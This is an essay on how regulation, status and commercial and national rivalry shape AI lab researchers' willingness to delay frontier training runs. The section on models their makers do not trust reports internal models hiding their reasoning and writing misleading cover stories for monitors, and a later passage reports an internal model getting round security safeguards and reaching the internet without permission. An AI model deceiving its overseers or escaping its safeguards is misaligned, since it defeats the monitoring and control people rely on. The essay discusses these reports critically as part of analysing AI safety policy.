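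He wants a law that would make such access compulsory and let the government block internal training as well as releases. Johnson reports that he is open to limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, but is more enthusiastic about blocking powerful new models until safety has improved to match. His preferred rule would make safety work the fastest route to a stronger model, so researchers driven by curiosity or ambition would have a reason to do it. They would also be tempted to declare it finished too soon. A limit on computing power, which Lifland prefers, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of whether a model is safe.

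### Models that their makers do not trust

Some of the doubts Mills reported among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI concern the safety tests. Sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher warned that models smarter than their makers would "in fact be able to trick us successfully". If so, extra weeks of testing could reassure an eager team without reducing the risk.

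Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Internal use would prevent misuse by the public, but researchers could still satisfy their curiosity, impress their colleagues and use each model to build the next. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

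*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Such an incident can show researchers that they underestimated the hazard, but only after something has gone wrong. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Those limits would have to change as the technology does.

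Mills's report is good evidence that some employees at both companies have serious doubts, but it cannot show what share of the staff do, because worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter.

### Whistleblowers and auditors

Mills does not name the employees who voiced these fears. A law can make it safer for researchers to object openly and harder for a company to hide an accident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These include cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control, so the law also covers incidents inside the lab.

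The whistleblower protection in SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models might be the first to notice that an experiment is dangerous, but may have to rely on other laws for protection.

SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut in November, so the fine alone would hardly affect its plans. Having to report an incident may matter more to researchers who care about their reputations, because it makes a careless experiment harder to hide.

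Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors will see most experiments only after they have happened, but the audits could still influence researchers who expect to have to explain why they went ahead.

### Whether caution earns status

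Researchers would be more willing to stop an experiment if their colleagues admired them for it. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for a responsible practice. He says he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the same practice. If he is right, talented people can reward caution through their choice of employer.

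His account has an obvious weakness, because he is describing his own company's success. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that job candidates may praise a practice they don't much care about to seem a good cultural fit. A reputation for caution can also help a company hire the people it needs to build stronger models faster.

*Pacing the Frontier* now has 1,386 signatories, including the OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman. Researchers can therefore publicly support a slower pace and still have high standing in the field. But famous scientists risk less than junior engineers do, and it is much easier to ask for tools to slow the whole industry, as the signatories did, than to tell a colleague to cancel a training run.

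Worried staff do not always seem to get their way, however. Several employees told Mills that executives did not appreciate how severe the risks were. Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day the company went public. People in the industry also dismiss those who expect AI to end in catastrophe as "doomers".

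None of this shows directly how labs treat cautious researchers. Promotion records would be better evidence. A lab could compare the later careers of researchers who delayed an experiment with those of colleagues who launched one, and check which group received more computing power for their next projects. The transfer of senior leaders to safety work at Anthropic offers a chance to see how such a choice affects careers. If those leaders keep their influence and ambitious colleagues ask to join them, caution has probably gained status.

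### Commercial and national rivalry

Some critics think researchers' attitudes matter little compared with money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money" unless regulation changes the incentives. He doubts that the AI industry should regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. When he wrote this in September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion.

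Under the earlier inequality, Karpf's argument succeeds only if the money alone outweighs the harm the researcher counts. In the example, the researcher counted the expected harm as 1 and the money was worth only 0.5, so the researcher went ahead only because of curiosity and credit. If the money were worth 1.2, the researcher would go ahead without either. Reforms that made researchers more patient or less eager for credit would then change nothing, unless they also led researchers to give the harm more weight or estimate it more accurately.

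National rivalry could have the same effect. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. On that view, even an exceptionally careful culture in American labs could not provide enough time.

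Recent events give this argument only partial support. Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed training without a guarantee that rivals would wait equally long, although such a guarantee had helped biologists keep to a moratorium. Investors did not immediately punish Anthropic either, since its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. But Nolan notes that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, so investors may have been reacting to those instead. The delay was also short, and the company had just raised a record sum. A delay that let a competitor overtake Anthropic would be a harder test of the argument.

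Competition between companies and between countries may limit how long a lab can delay a training run, but its staff still influence what happens during the delay. One team might spend six weeks looking for reasons not to start the run, while another might spend them making sure it can start on the first permitted day.
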